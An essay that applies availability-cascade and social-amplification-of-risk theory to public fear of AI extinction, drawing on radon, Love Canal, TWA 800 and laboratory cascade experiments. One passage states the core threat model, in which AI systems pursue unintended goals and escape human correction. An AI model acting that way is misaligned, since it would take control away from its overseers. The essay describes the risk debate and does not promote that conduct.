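# Availability Cascades and the Social Amplification of Risk: The Case of AI Extinction Risk

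## Risk scares, and the AI debate since 2022

People often fear hazards that specialists rate as minor and worry little about others that kill thousands a year. Social scientists have two well-known models of how this happens. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) traces many scares to availability cascades, in which a belief gains plausibility because more people voice it. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) examines how scientists, journalists, activists and agencies strengthen or weaken a warning as they pass it on. Both models bear on a newer fear, that artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity. That fear moved from specialist circles to the front pages in 2023, lost ground in 2024 and came back in 2025 and 2026.

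In New Jersey in the 1980s, public reactions to radon did not match the risk. Radon is a radioactive gas that causes cancer and seeps into basements from rock and soil that contain uranium. It was widespread in New Jersey homes, and officials worried that publicity would set off a panic, but the journalist Russell (1988) reported in *Placing Risk Between Panic and Apathy* that many residents ignored the warnings. Then the state tried to get rid of soil that held radon-emitting waste from an old luminescent-paint factory by mixing it with ordinary dirt and dumping it in an abandoned quarry near the rural town of Vernon. State experts thought the threat insignificant, but angry residents threatened civil disobedience and blocked the dump.

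The national picture was much the same. In a study released in 1987, about 75 career officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ranked 31 environmental problems. *EPA's perspective on risks from residential radon exposure* reports that indoor radon and workers' exposure to carcinogens ranked highest for cancer risk. Bostrom (1994), in *Risk Perception, Communication, and Management*, compared this ranking with Roper opinion polls, whose respondents put hazardous waste sites at the top of 25 problems and radon at or near the bottom. The EPA officials had placed hazardous waste in the middle or lower, because few people live close enough to a site for it to harm them. Congress largely dictated the agency's programmes, which matched the polls more closely than they matched the officials' ranking. Kasperson and colleagues gave other examples of public under-reaction: smoking, driving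 without a seat belt, and aflatoxin, a potent natural carcinogen in peanut butter.

The public and technical experts disagreed partly because they were measuring different things, though some frustrated experts blamed ignorance. A technical risk estimate usually multiplies the probability of an event by the harm it would do, so a rare catastrophe and a common small accident can come out equal. Most people also care whether they chose the risk, whether it falls fairly, whether they have any control over it, and whether someone is to blame. Peter Sandman, who ran a research programme on environmental communication at Rutgers University, told Russell that nobody was to blame for the gas in people's basements, which was "God's radon". Someone was to blame for the soil. In a study that Russell also described, members of the League of Women Voters and college students ranked nuclear power the riskiest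 of 30 activities and technologies, while technical experts ranked it twentieth. Some of that gap surely comes from error about the chance of dying in a reactor accident, and some comes from a different view of what makes a danger bad.

### Judging danger by what comes to mind

When people misjudge the odds, the availability heuristic is often suspected. This is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1973) introduced the idea in *Availability* and thought it a sensible shortcut most of the time, since common events are generally easier to recall than rare ones. It misleads when something other than frequency makes an example memorable. A driver who passes an overturned car will, for a while, think an accident more likely, though the road is no more dangerous than before.

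Their experiments mostly used more mundane questions, which had the advantage of having right answers. In one, 152 people judged whether each of five letters, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of the letters, presumably because it is much easier to think of words that begin with K than words with K as the third letter.

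Textbooks often apply the idea to causes of death, though the evidence there is weaker than its fame suggests. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked volunteers in Oregon to estimate how many Americans die each year from 41 causes. On average, the volunteers thought accidents killed about as many people as all diseases together, although disease kills about 15 times as many. They also judged floods deadlier than asthma, which kills nine times as many people. The researchers suspected that newspapers caused these errors by giving far more space to violent deaths than to quiet ones.

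News outlets still over-report dramatic deaths. For 2023, Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared deaths from 15 causes in the United States with coverage in three large news outlets. Heart disease and cancer made up 56% of the deaths and 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism took more than half of the coverage. It is doubtful, however, that skewed coverage skews people's judgment of risk. *The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) reanalysed the 1978 American data together with a German and a Swiss replication. The media over-reported dramatic deaths in all three datasets, but people overestimated those deaths only in the American one, and the pooled data gave moderate evidence that people do not overestimate them. The number of cases people could recall among their own family, friends and acquaintances did predict their estimates.

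So lurid coverage does not automatically lead people to overestimate a risk, and an account of a scare based only on newspapers should make a reader suspicious. Pachur limited the result to estimates of how often people die from a given cause, leaving open whether coverage changes how worried people are or what they want governments to do.

### The claim that AI could cause extinction

Companies are trying to build AI systems that outperform people at nearly everything. The basic claim about extinction risk is that if such systems come to pursue goals their makers did not intend, people may be unable to stop or correct them, and the result could be the death of everyone or a permanent loss of human control. Brown (2026), in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, reported a blunter version from people inside the industry, who said that AI could exterminate humanity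 within the decade.

Several founders of the field consider the risk serious. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who share a Turing Award (computing's highest prize) for their work on the methods behind modern AI, signed a one-sentence warning in 2023, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The third winner of that award, Yann LeCun, then chief scientist at Meta, called such talk "preposterously ridiculous". *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI* (Heaven, June 2023) quotes him and Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere and thought the subject "an absurd use of our time". Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, saw no more evidence for the danger than there had been in 1950.

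Other critics object more to the priority given to the risk than to the claim that it exists. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) accepted that progress in 2023 had perhaps raised the chance of a rogue AI killing everyone. But they argued that people who use AI recklessly or maliciously will do serious harm much sooner, and that the rules industry leaders were asking for would entrench those leaders' power. They inferred that most signatories must think the danger is a long way off, because anyone who really believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill us all should be shutting down data centres.

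That inference was fair in May 2023 but is much weaker now. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". By then several executives had endorsed slowing development for safety reasons, according to *A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios* (SecurityWeek, 2026). Endorsing a slowdown is still much less than switching off the machines, so part of the challenge stands.

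Nobody can settle the dispute by counting past cases. The chance of dying in a car crash comes from a tally of crashes; a study published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975 put it at about 1 in 4,000 a year. The same study put the chance of dying in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion, but that estimate depended much more on how the analysts set up the calculation, and critics complained that it left out delayed deaths. There is even less evidence for estimating the chance of extinction from AI. It has never happened, but that is weak evidence about machines nobody has built yet, and nobody could have observed any other outcome, since an extinction would leave no survivors.

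News outlets still report numerical estimates of the risk. An Anthropic safety researcher put the chance that AI kills all humans in the next ten years above 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Nikola Jurkovic, another researcher, gave a 50% risk to humanity by 2030 in an essay addressed to loved ones, reported in Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026). The two figures cover different periods and perhaps different outcomes, so they may conflict less than they seem to. Both are considered judgments rather than observed frequencies, though they may rest on good arguments and close knowledge of the systems.

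Tversky and Kahneman suggested that when an event seems so unusual that history is no guide, people try to imagine a story that leads to it. The event then seems probable if a vivid story comes to mind and impossible if none does. To illustrate the first error, they described a film about a malfunction that starts a nuclear war, which leaves its audience thinking such a war more likely. For the second, they cited a study of flood plains where managers could not picture a flood worse than those they had lived through. Someone who finds AI extinction obvious after watching a film about it and someone who finds it absurd because no story comes to mind are relying on the same shortcut. Pachur's respondents seem to have checked their judgments by thinking of people they knew, which doesn't help with an event that has no victims so far.

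### The main events, 2022 to 2026

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT, a chatbot that soon gives the general public its first direct experience of a capable AI system.
- March 2023: Elon Musk and many people who work in AI sign an open letter seeking a pause in AI development.
- 30 May 2023: hundreds of executives and academics sign the one-sentence extinction statement, two months after the letter, as the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) noted.
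- 1–2 November 2023: Britain hosts the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park.
- 29 September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes a California bill, SB 1047, that would have obliged developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm.
- January 2025: President Trump revokes his predecessor's executive order on AI safety and makes American dominance in AI the aim of federal policy.
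- October 2025: Hinton, Bengio and many other public figures call for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) until scientists agree that it is safe.
- 8 September 2026: Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigns from Anthropic with a public warning that draws 24.1 million views, and others at the leading companies follow with warnings of their own, as told in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026).
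- 24 November 2026: more than two dozen sources describe a dangerous and widening gap between AI's power and human control to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*.

The technology changed greatly over these four years. At the end of 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI systems have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, neither of which ChatGPT could do in 2022.

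### How a belief spreads, and whether it is true

Coxon's post and the warnings that followed it resemble a cascade, in which one person speaks and others then find it easier to speak. But the people who gave these warnings may each have watched the same systems improve and drawn their own conclusions. Knowing which happened would help explain why they spoke, but it would not settle whether AI will kill everyone, which is a question about machines.

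Kuran and Sunstein are better known for writing about scares they thought unfounded, but in their usage a cascade need not be a mistake. Their examples include McCarthyism, the struggle for black civil rights and the campaigns against smoking. Smoking also appears on Kasperson and colleagues' list of dangers that the public took too lightly. Cigarettes cause lung cancer, whatever part imitation and social pressure played in turning people against them. Kuran and Sunstein also wrote that campaigns to start a cascade often do good by rousing the public about a neglected problem.

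Kasperson and colleagues seem to reject any distinction between actual and perceived risk. They argued that risk has meaning only in terms of how people think about the world, so there is no "true" risk for society to distort. This helps explain why people object to a dump, but it is harder to accept as an account of who gets ill. A family that sleeps above a radon-filled basement breathes in the same dose whatever the neighbours think of it. Similarly, extinction will either happen or not, whatever people think of the risk.

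How a belief spread does matter to an outsider in one respect, because it affects how much weight to give the number of people who hold it. If a thousand people are worried because each noticed that the others were, their number adds very little to the evidence the first few had. The same applies to people who are not worried. Homeowners who skip a radon test because nobody else on their street has done one add no evidence that their basements are safe.

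## How a belief spreads by imitation and social pressure

Hardly anyone has tested the soil at a chemical dump, whether they worry about it or not. Finding out about a risk takes time and skill, so most people go by what others seem to think. Kuran and Sunstein built their model on this. They noted that collisions with deer killed 100 people in the United States in 1996, yet many Americans who dread industrial waste think of deer as the gentle animals in *Bambi*. They blamed the mass media, which reported constantly on waste and hardly ever on deer. This explanation may be too simple, since Pachur found that people did not generally overestimate deaths from causes that newspapers over-report. Still, few people can have learned to fear dumps from personal experience, so they must have learned it from others.

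People's public statements about a risk do not always match their private views. In Kuran and Sunstein's account, each person has a private judgment of how large a risk is, a private sense of how tolerable it is, and a private wish about what the government should do. Each has a public version that others see. An official who has read the reports and considers a waste spill harmless may still give a speech full of concern. Preference falsification is saying in public something other than what one privately wants, and knowledge falsification is misstating what one believes. Kuran and Sunstein did not mean either term as an accusation. Someone who knows nothing about a subject and nods along with the professionals in a meeting is also falsifying, and doing so probably makes the meeting better.

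People can react only to the beliefs that others express publicly. They may take those beliefs as evidence about the risk, or as a sign of which opinions are safe to voice. Kuran and Sunstein treated these two reactions separately, then combined them.

### Learning from what others do

In an informational cascade, people who know little about a subject adopt a belief because others appear to hold it. In Kuran and Sunstein's illustration, Ames seems to believe that a waste dump is dangerous. Barr had serious doubts but believes it because Ames does. Cotton would have dismissed the idea as silly but accepts it because Ames and Barr do. By the time Entin hears about the dump, all his friends agree, and he reasons that they can't all be wrong. None of them is being foolish, though Ames may be the only one who knew anything about the dump.

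In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, the economists Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) turned this kind of reasoning into a model simple enough to work through by hand. It applies to any behaviour that people can adopt or reject. Suppose neighbours decide one after another whether to stop drinking from their wells, which all draw on one source that is as likely to be contaminated as clean. Each neighbour has a private test kit that gives the right answer 70% of the time. They can see whether earlier neighbours switched to bottled water, but not anyone else's test result.

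Ann goes first and follows her test. Suppose it reads "contaminated" and she switches. Bob can infer her result from her choice. If his own test agrees, he switches too. If it reads "clean", the two results cancel out and he tosses a coin. If Carol sees that both have switched, she knows that Ann's test read "contaminated" and that Bob's probably did. Even if her own test reads "clean", she should put the chance of contamination at about 57% and switch. Because she would switch whatever her test read, nobody can infer her result from her choice. Dan therefore learns nothing from it and switches for the same reason, as does everyone after him. If Ann and Bob had chosen differently from each other, their evidence would have cancelled out and Carol would have been in Ann's position.

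Suppose the source really is contaminated. Ann and Bob both get correct results with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and both switch. With probability 0.21 Ann's result is right and Bob's is wrong, and half the time Bob's coin makes him switch anyway, which adds 0.105. So the first two both switch 59.5% of the time. By the same arithmetic, they both keep drinking the water 19.5% of the time. In the remaining 21% of cases they make different choices, and the next pair starts again. The crowd therefore ends up right with probability 0.595 ÷ (0.595 + 0.195), or about 75%, and wrong about 25% of the time. For tests that are right with probability *p*, the chance of a correct cascade is *p*(*p* + 1) ÷ [2(1 − *p* + *p*²)].

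That is a small gain from so many tests, since one neighbour acting alone would be right 70% of the time. If the neighbours posted their results on a noticeboard, the majority of 11 tests would be right 92% of the time, and with enough tests the answer would be almost certain. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of three decades of this research, reports that watching what others do yields less than half of the improvement that pooling all the evidence would bring, no matter how good the private evidence is. When private evidence is barely better than guessing, watching others is almost useless.

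The order in which people act can change what everyone does. If the first two tests read "contaminated" and the next two "clean", everyone switches, but if the same four results come in the opposite order, nobody does. A slightly better-informed leader can make the crowd less accurate. If everyone knows that Ann's kit is a little more accurate than theirs, Bob copies her, and the whole neighbourhood relies on one test. The crowd is then right only a little more than 70% of the time, compared with 75% without a leader. The survey mentions an old remedy from the Talmud, which says that the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, which kept the junior judges from deferring to their elders.

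### Why such a consensus breaks easily

The thousandth neighbour to switch has no better reason for it than Carol had. Suppose the health department now tests the well and publishes a result of "clean". Even if the test is right only 60% of the time, anyone whose own kit also reads "clean" should go back to the well, and people start acting on their own evidence again. The crowd may then settle on avoiding the well again or on using it. Bikhchandani and colleagues gave the example of oat bran, which became popular when early medical reports indicated that it lowers cholesterol and fell out of favour when a new study contradicted them. A later study suggested that it is moderately effective after all.

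A crowd can reverse itself just because people suspect that circumstances have changed. In one worked example, the crowd had more than a 9% chance of reversing itself, although the truth had only a 5% chance of changing.

These cascades depend on people having to choose from a limited set of options. Adding a few more options to the original two would not prevent cascades. But if Carol could show exactly how worried she was, for instance by replacing any share of her water from none to all, her choice would reflect her own test and her neighbours could learn from it. According to the survey, cascades generally do not form when people can fine-tune their actions like this. In ordinary conversation about a risk, people can express degrees of worry and give reasons, so conversation should be less prone to cascades than a petition, which people either sign or don't.

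### What happened in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the idea on volunteers. Each volunteer saw a private draw from one of two urns, heard the earlier guesses, and then announced a guess about which urn it was. Correct guesses earned money. Rational cascades formed in most rounds where the early draws made them possible. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, replicated the experiment and added a version that rewarded people for conforming to what others reported. They also observed substantial cascades.

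The volunteers did not always follow the theory, though. In Anderson and Holt's experiment, people who held evidence against the cascade went against it more than a quarter of the time. Each sequence had only six people, so these departures had little time to affect the outcome. In *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues ran sequences of 20 and 40 people, whose private evidence was right either five times in nine or six times in nine. According to the theory, a cascade should have formed in practically every sequence and lasted to the end. Cascades formed in all 322 sequences, but only 25 lasted to the end. The rest collapsed, and often a new one formed and collapsed too.

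On average, 84% of the people who broke a cascade held private evidence against it, so others could learn something useful from their choice. When a cascade collapsed and the opposite one formed, the switch was more often from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

So people seem to trust their own evidence more than the simple model assumes, and a crowd that has gone wrong has some chance of correcting itself. It is less clear how far this applies outside the laboratory. Everyone in these experiments had evidence of their own and knew how reliable it was. In a scare over a chemical, most people have almost no evidence of their own, so fewer people are in a position to break the cascade.

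### Going along to avoid trouble

In a reputational cascade, people voice a belief, or keep quiet about doubts, to win approval or avoid criticism. Nobody has to change their mind. Kuran and Sunstein imagine three people discussing Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State beside a buried chemical dump. The alarm there is one of their main cases. A and B say the area is dangerously contaminated. C is not convinced, but agrees aloud to avoid looking stupid or callous.

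Kuran and Sunstein described approval as a subsidy on an opinion and disapproval as a tax. Even mild disapproval can keep people quiet. When nearly everyone thinks a place is deadly, someone who agrees need not explain why, while someone who disagrees has to give reasons at length, and many doubters would rather be left alone. Some people guard against disapproval in advance. An official who believes a spill is harmless may sound worried in case the public later decides it is dangerous, which they called reputational insurance. Others go further and attack people they privately agree with, for example by calling for the removal of an official who urges calm.

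Experiments support the idea that people will say what they don't believe. The psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched another in length, when two were plainly wrong. When a group of his confederates all gave the same wrong answer, people went along about a third of the time. They did so much less often when a single confederate gave a different answer from the rest. Asch's task had nothing to do with risk. The strangers in the room also had no power over anybody, so pressure from an employer or a neighbour might well be stronger.

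The pressure grows as more people give in to it. Suppose a few journalists and politicians condemn a company over a spill, hoping to help their careers. The people who notice first join in to appear virtuous, and the louder criticism reaches others who also care what people think of them. The criticism spreads in steps because people differ in when they notice it and how much they care what others think.

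How far a belief spreads can depend on very small differences within a group. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) illustrates this with an imaginary riot. A person's threshold is the number of others who must join before that person does. Suppose 100 people are in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, the two of them are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by another with threshold 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody else joins.

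At each step, the share of people taking part equals the share whose thresholds are no higher than the share taking part at the step before. The process stops when that share no longer changes. This happens at 100 people in the first crowd and at one in the second, although the crowds differ only in one person's threshold, and only by one. Granovetter remarked that newspapers would report the first event as the work of a crowd of radicals and the second as the act of a lone troublemaker among solid citizens. He concluded that it is risky to infer what individuals are like from what a group does.

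The same holds if the people in the square are deciding whether to admit to a doubt. If nobody in a room speaks up, they may all agree, or they may all have doubts and be waiting for someone else to speak first. Granovetter's thresholds do not depend on the motive. He applied them to fear of arrest and to strikes, but also to rumours, where the threshold is how many people someone must hear a story from before believing it. Finding a pattern that fits the thresholds therefore does not show whether people were persuaded or pressured.

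The riot that fizzles out depends heavily on Granovetter's assumption that people act exactly at their thresholds. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) let people sometimes act a little early or late, and let those who had joined drop out. At one of the noise levels they used, people deviated from their thresholds about 3% of the time on average, and the extreme sensitivity to who was in the crowd largely vanished. Someone with a threshold of 2 will sometimes join after only one other person has acted, which can be enough to get the riot past the gap in thresholds.

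Chance can also start a riot that would otherwise never begin. If all 100 people have a threshold of 1, they are far more willing to riot on average than Granovetter's first crowd, but nobody will go first. With a little randomness, somebody eventually does. Macy and Evtushenko suggested that this may help explain surprises such as the Arab Spring and the collapse of the Soviet Union. All these crowds were simulated or imagined, so the results follow from the assumptions and do not show how any real crowd behaves.

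Economists generally expect conformity to be more stable when it rests on punishment than when it rests on imitation. Later followers in an informational cascade add no evidence, but when people conform out of fear, each new follower is one more person who may disapprove of dissent, so the pressure increases. Bikhchandani and colleagues wrote that small shocks overturn fear-based conformity only when people happen to be close to the borderline between conforming and dissenting. Kuran and Sunstein put more weight on sudden reversals, citing the persistence and abrupt fall of communism. The two views are compatible if fear can maintain a consensus for decades while the number of private doubters grows unnoticed.

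### How the two parts feed each other

Suppose a fourth person, D, finds that everyone who has spoken about Love Canal is alarmed. She does not know that C was only pretending, to avoid looking callous. D becomes sincerely alarmed, though she would have felt safe if she had heard C's doubts, and she may pass her fear on to people who trust her.

The availability heuristic strengthens the effect. Every expression of alarm, sincere or not, makes the danger easier to bring to mind, and people who judge by what comes to mind will think it more likely. The alarm need not come from new people, since Kuran and Sunstein cited experiments in which people believed a statement more after hearing it repeatedly. People often suspect that others are partly insincere but, Kuran and Sunstein argued, don't discount what they hear enough.

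In an availability cascade, public talk changes what people privately think and what they dare to say. What they then say makes the public talk more lopsided, which influences the next people to hear it. A striking event usually starts the process, and availability entrepreneurs often try to start or steer it. Many of these entrepreneurs are sincere. They use the availability heuristic like everybody else, and they spend their time with others who share their fears.

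In a milder example, the American press runs stories every December suggesting that suicides rise over the holidays, although the rate between Thanksgiving and New Year is not unusually high. Kuran and Sunstein traced the stories partly to suicide hotlines, which need donations and find people most generous at the end of the tax year, and partly to reporters who don't check the claim. The hotlines save lives, and the money they raise may well do more good than the false impression does harm.

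As one view becomes more available, contrary views and evidence disappear from public discussion, a process called an unavailability cascade. Kuran and Sunstein described a resident who at first thinks her neighbours and the newspapers are overreacting. She can find others who agree, and she reads sceptical editorials. Then some of the sceptics change their minds and others fall silent. As she meets fewer of them each week, she begins to wonder whether she has missed something obvious. When she gives in too, the remaining doubters have one fewer person to talk to. Eventually, doubts that people once kept to themselves may no longer occur to anyone. The same process can hide a real danger when the people who fall silent are the ones who were worried.

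Learning and social pressure do not always work in the same direction. When a powerful lobbyist with a bad reputation declares a chemical safe, listeners may privately trust the chemical less but publicly agree with him more. In the scares Kuran and Sunstein studied, however, many people raised the alarm at once, which made it hard to dismiss as one person's scheme and increasingly awkward to dispute. Laboratory experiments have tested parts of this account, such as copying, conformity and the effect of repetition. Kuran and Sunstein relied on case histories for the claim that these parts work together in a real scare.

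### What has to be in place

The model does not predict that any frightening claim will spread. Kuran and Sunstein set out several conditions:

- Most people have little reliable information of their own about the claim.
- People differ in how readily they respond to others. If everyone were alike, all would react at the same moment. But if their preconceptions differ so much that they ignore one another, nothing spreads.
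- Many people are willing to shade what they say to protect their standing. The reputational part needs this, although a purely informational cascade does not.
- Enough people are receptive to begin with. In the United States of the 1990s, a warning about nuclear power could take off much more easily than a warning about sugar, because people could see at once how inconvenient it would be to give up sugar.
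- Usually, some striking event gets it going.

A cascade does not strictly need a triggering event. The event is also the condition most likely to mislead, because a disaster that sets off a cascade will frighten many people who have not heard from anyone else.

### One event, many separate reactions

In a cascade, the alarm of some people frightens others, whose alarm frightens still more. Kuran and Sunstein distinguish this from an event that makes millions of people independently detect a serious risk at the same time. Such an event is a common shock, not a cascade, even if all of them use the availability heuristic and their alarm produces a new law.

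Kuran and Sunstein used the crash of TWA Flight 800, which killed all 230 people on board in 1996, to illustrate a fast cascade. Rumours of a bomb or a missile spread widely. When they wrote, three years later, investigators had recovered about 95% of the wreckage and found no evidence of either, though the cause was still unknown. (In 2000 the US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that fuel vapour had exploded in a tank, most likely because of an electrical fault.) Kuran and Sunstein saw signs that officials never believed in terrorism but "simply pretended to take the claims seriously", since denying them would have seemed callous or reckless.

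A White House commission proposed extensive safeguards against terrorism 45 days after its creation, and within a month President Clinton had signed most of them into law. Kuran and Sunstein cited estimates of $400 million a year in direct costs to taxpayers and more than $6 billion including costs to consumers and producers. They suspected that the measures would lead to more deaths by making flying slower and more expensive, because some passengers would switch to driving, which is far more dangerous.

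The crash is an awkward illustration of Kuran and Sunstein's own test, because the sudden death of 230 people would frighten many travellers separately as they watched the same news. The rumours are some evidence of social influence, and so is the officials' pretence, if Kuran and Sunstein read the officials correctly. Some people probably caught their fear from others, while others would probably have been just as afraid had they heard only the bare facts of the crash, but Kuran and Sunstein didn't measure how many people were in each group.

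The timing of a change in belief can suggest whether people influenced one another. According to Kuran and Sunstein, people who react independently and in the same way change their minds at the same time, while in a cascade some are convinced at the first sign of trouble and others only after many have joined. But a belief can also spread gradually because people hear the news on different days or because new evidence arrives bit by bit. Stronger evidence of a cascade would be that people exposed to others' alarm became more alarmed than similar people who knew the same facts but were not exposed to it. Such evidence is rarely available for a national scare.

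### Limits of the model

According to Kuran and Sunstein, a cascade becomes less likely as more people have reliable information of their own, although pressure groups may still discourage people from speaking frankly. People are also less willing to act on a warning when they know what they would have to give up. Widely reported evidence about the dangers of X-rays and driving changed behaviour only a little, because everyone can see what giving them up would mean. Even after years of heavy coverage of AIDS, a significant share of gay men in the United States still had unprotected sex in the late 1980s, which Kuran and Sunstein attribute to sexual drives, the norms of particular groups and people's ability to rationalise, among other things.

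A cascade can also spread through one group and stop at its edge, because people listen mainly to those they trust. A reassurance from chemical manufacturers, for example, may make some listeners more suspicious. Another group may have a cascade in the opposite direction. Kuran and Sunstein's examples include one group that comes to agree that global warming is a fraud and another that decides all pesticides are a grave threat to health. They add that a small group that resists the general view may be closer to the truth than everyone else. People who belong to several groups may say different things in each. A graduate student might play down a toxic spill to her sceptical advisers and exaggerate it to a reporter, without telling either what she thinks.

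The same facts can support several stable outcomes, which makes prediction difficult. Kuran and Sunstein used this to explain why nuclear power was widely accepted in France and widely feared in the United States, two countries with similar cultures and economies. They conceded that small accidents of history can make a huge difference and that nobody can always identify them, even afterwards. This may well be true, but it makes the model hard to refute, since a scare, no scare, and a scare that collapses are all consistent with it.

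Even the simplest version of the theory, with two options, is hard to test from choices alone. Goeree and colleagues pointed out that an observer who sees only people's choices can make any sequence fit the basic theory by assuming suitable private evidence behind each choice. To rule out even one sequence, the observer needs a further assumption, such as that people sometimes follow their own evidence when the evidence is tied. Laboratory experimenters know what each person saw, but researchers elsewhere have to find another way to learn what people knew and believed before they heard from one another.

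## How risk signals are strengthened or weakened on the way to the public

When a dump leaks, a scientist usually takes measurements, an agency decides which ones to publish, a reporter writes a story and neighbours pass on the gist. Kuran and Sunstein focused mostly on what happens among the neighbours. Kasperson and colleagues tried to trace the warning's whole route, from the scientist to the effects on companies, industries and even unrelated technologies.

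Nevada's Nuclear Waste Project Office paid for part of Kasperson and colleagues' work while the state was fighting a plan to bury nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain. Researchers already had several explanations for public alarm about such projects. Psychologists pointed to how individuals think, anthropologists to culture, and scholars of technological controversies to clashes between interest groups. Kasperson and colleagues thought each explanation was partly right and proposed a framework that could include them all.

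### From an event to the public

The framework starts with a risk event, such as an accident, a leak, the discovery of polluted ground, or just a report of harm. People sometimes experience the event directly, as when a flood enters their house, but they usually learn about it from signals that come through amplification stations. These include scientists who assess the risk, public agencies, news media, activist groups, opinion leaders, and networks of friends and co-workers. Everyone who hears about the risk is also a station, because people alter what they have heard when they pass it on.

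The idea comes from communications theory, in which each transmitter strengthens some incoming signals, weakens others, adds or drops a few, and sends out a new message. In this theory, "amplification" covers both strengthening and weakening. A message might begin with a bare fact, such as how much of a pollutant a factory emits each day. One person infers that the emission threatens health, another points out that it exceeds the legal limit, and a third adds a symbol such as "big business". Kasperson and colleagues suspected that adding or removing symbols was the most powerful way to strengthen or weaken a message.

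They hypothesised seven steps at each station. Imagine a resident of Vernon, the New Jersey town near the quarry where the state planned to dump radon-emitting soil:

1. She filters the signals and takes in only some of them, perhaps a headline about radioactive dirt but not the expected dose.
2. She decodes the message, and concludes that the state is sending somebody else's waste to her town.
3. She processes the information, often with a mental shortcut such as the availability heuristic.
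4. She attaches values to it. It seems unfair to her that a rural town should take the soil.
5. She talks to her neighbours, who help her interpret the news and confirm her reading of it.
6. She forms an intention, either to put up with the risk or to act against it or the officials in charge of it.
7. She acts, perhaps by joining a blockade.

Kasperson and colleagues offered this sequence as a hypothesis and did not test whether people go through it in this order.

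Filtering can begin with the experts. When the EPA acted on ethylene dibromide, a fumigant for soil and grain, in 1984, the public was very worried about chemicals in food and groundwater. The agency concentrated on those sources of exposure, although it knew that emissions from leaded petrol also exposed many people to the chemical. Politicians, journalists and the public therefore heard about contaminated food and water from the start, but not about contaminated air.

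Kasperson and colleagues expected four features of information about a risk to matter as it spreads: its volume, how much people dispute it, how dramatic it is, and the associations its words carry. They suggested that heavy coverage can alarm people even if it is accurate and balanced, since reassuring stories may not cancel out frightening ones. The physicist Alvin Weinberg had remarked that it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them. When experts argue in public, people may decide that nobody understands the hazard. The word "dump" has associations that "waste disposal facility" lacks.

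The other stage is society's response. People's mental shortcuts and values influence which risks they think are important. Political and social groups adopt a risk as a cause, and their members' views harden as the conflict grows. A place or product can acquire a stigma that makes people avoid it. People also look for signs of the future in an event, and this influence has proved easier to measure than the others.

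### Signal value

An event has high signal value if it suggests that a new risk has appeared or that a known risk is worse than people thought. A train crash that kills many people may cause little disturbance beyond the victims' families and friends, because people think they understand trains. A small accident at a nuclear reactor or genetic engineering laboratory may cause great concern, because people take it to mean that the technology is not under control and that worse accidents are coming.

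That reaction can be sensible, because the number of deaths so far is a poor guide to the danger of a new technology, and a harmless accident sometimes reveals a fault that could kill thousands. But the reaction can be a mistake if the accident shows that the safety systems work.

An event can have high signal value without hurting anyone. Kasperson and colleagues suggested that when officials resign on grounds of conscience, people may conclude that managers are hiding the risk. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in 2026 was an event of this kind. A regulator who explains that a contaminant in the water is less dangerous than many other things may convince people that officials don't care who gets hurt.

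### Ripple effects

Shortly before Kasperson and colleagues wrote, Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or, a prestigious cheese, because of bacterial contamination. French producers of the same cheese were pleased at first, but then worldwide consumption fell by more than 25%, regardless of who had made the cheese.

Kasperson and colleagues compared such effects to the ripples from a stone dropped in a pond. The first ripple reaches the victims, the next a company or agency, and later ones the rest of the industry or other technologies. The effects include lost sales, lower house prices, higher insurance costs, stricter regulation, protests and loss of trust. Other people then react to these effects and cause more. The 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island imposed enormous costs on the whole nuclear industry, although Kasperson and colleagues expected no deaths from it.

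A strong response to a risk can also increase the physical danger. Protesters who block a lorry carrying hazardous waste might cause a crash. Parents who refuse the measles vaccine because of the false claim that it causes autism put their own children, and other people's, at greater risk of measles.

Few researchers have documented ripple effects from one technology to another. Kasperson, Webler and colleagues (2022), in *The social amplification of risk framework*, reviewed later research and described one case. Participants in British workshops about new ways to remove carbon dioxide from the atmosphere distrusted assurances of safety because they had heard the same about fracking. "But they told us it was safe" was a common complaint. The workshops show that people connected the two technologies, but it is hard to say how much fracking had reduced their trust without comparable people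 who knew nothing about it.

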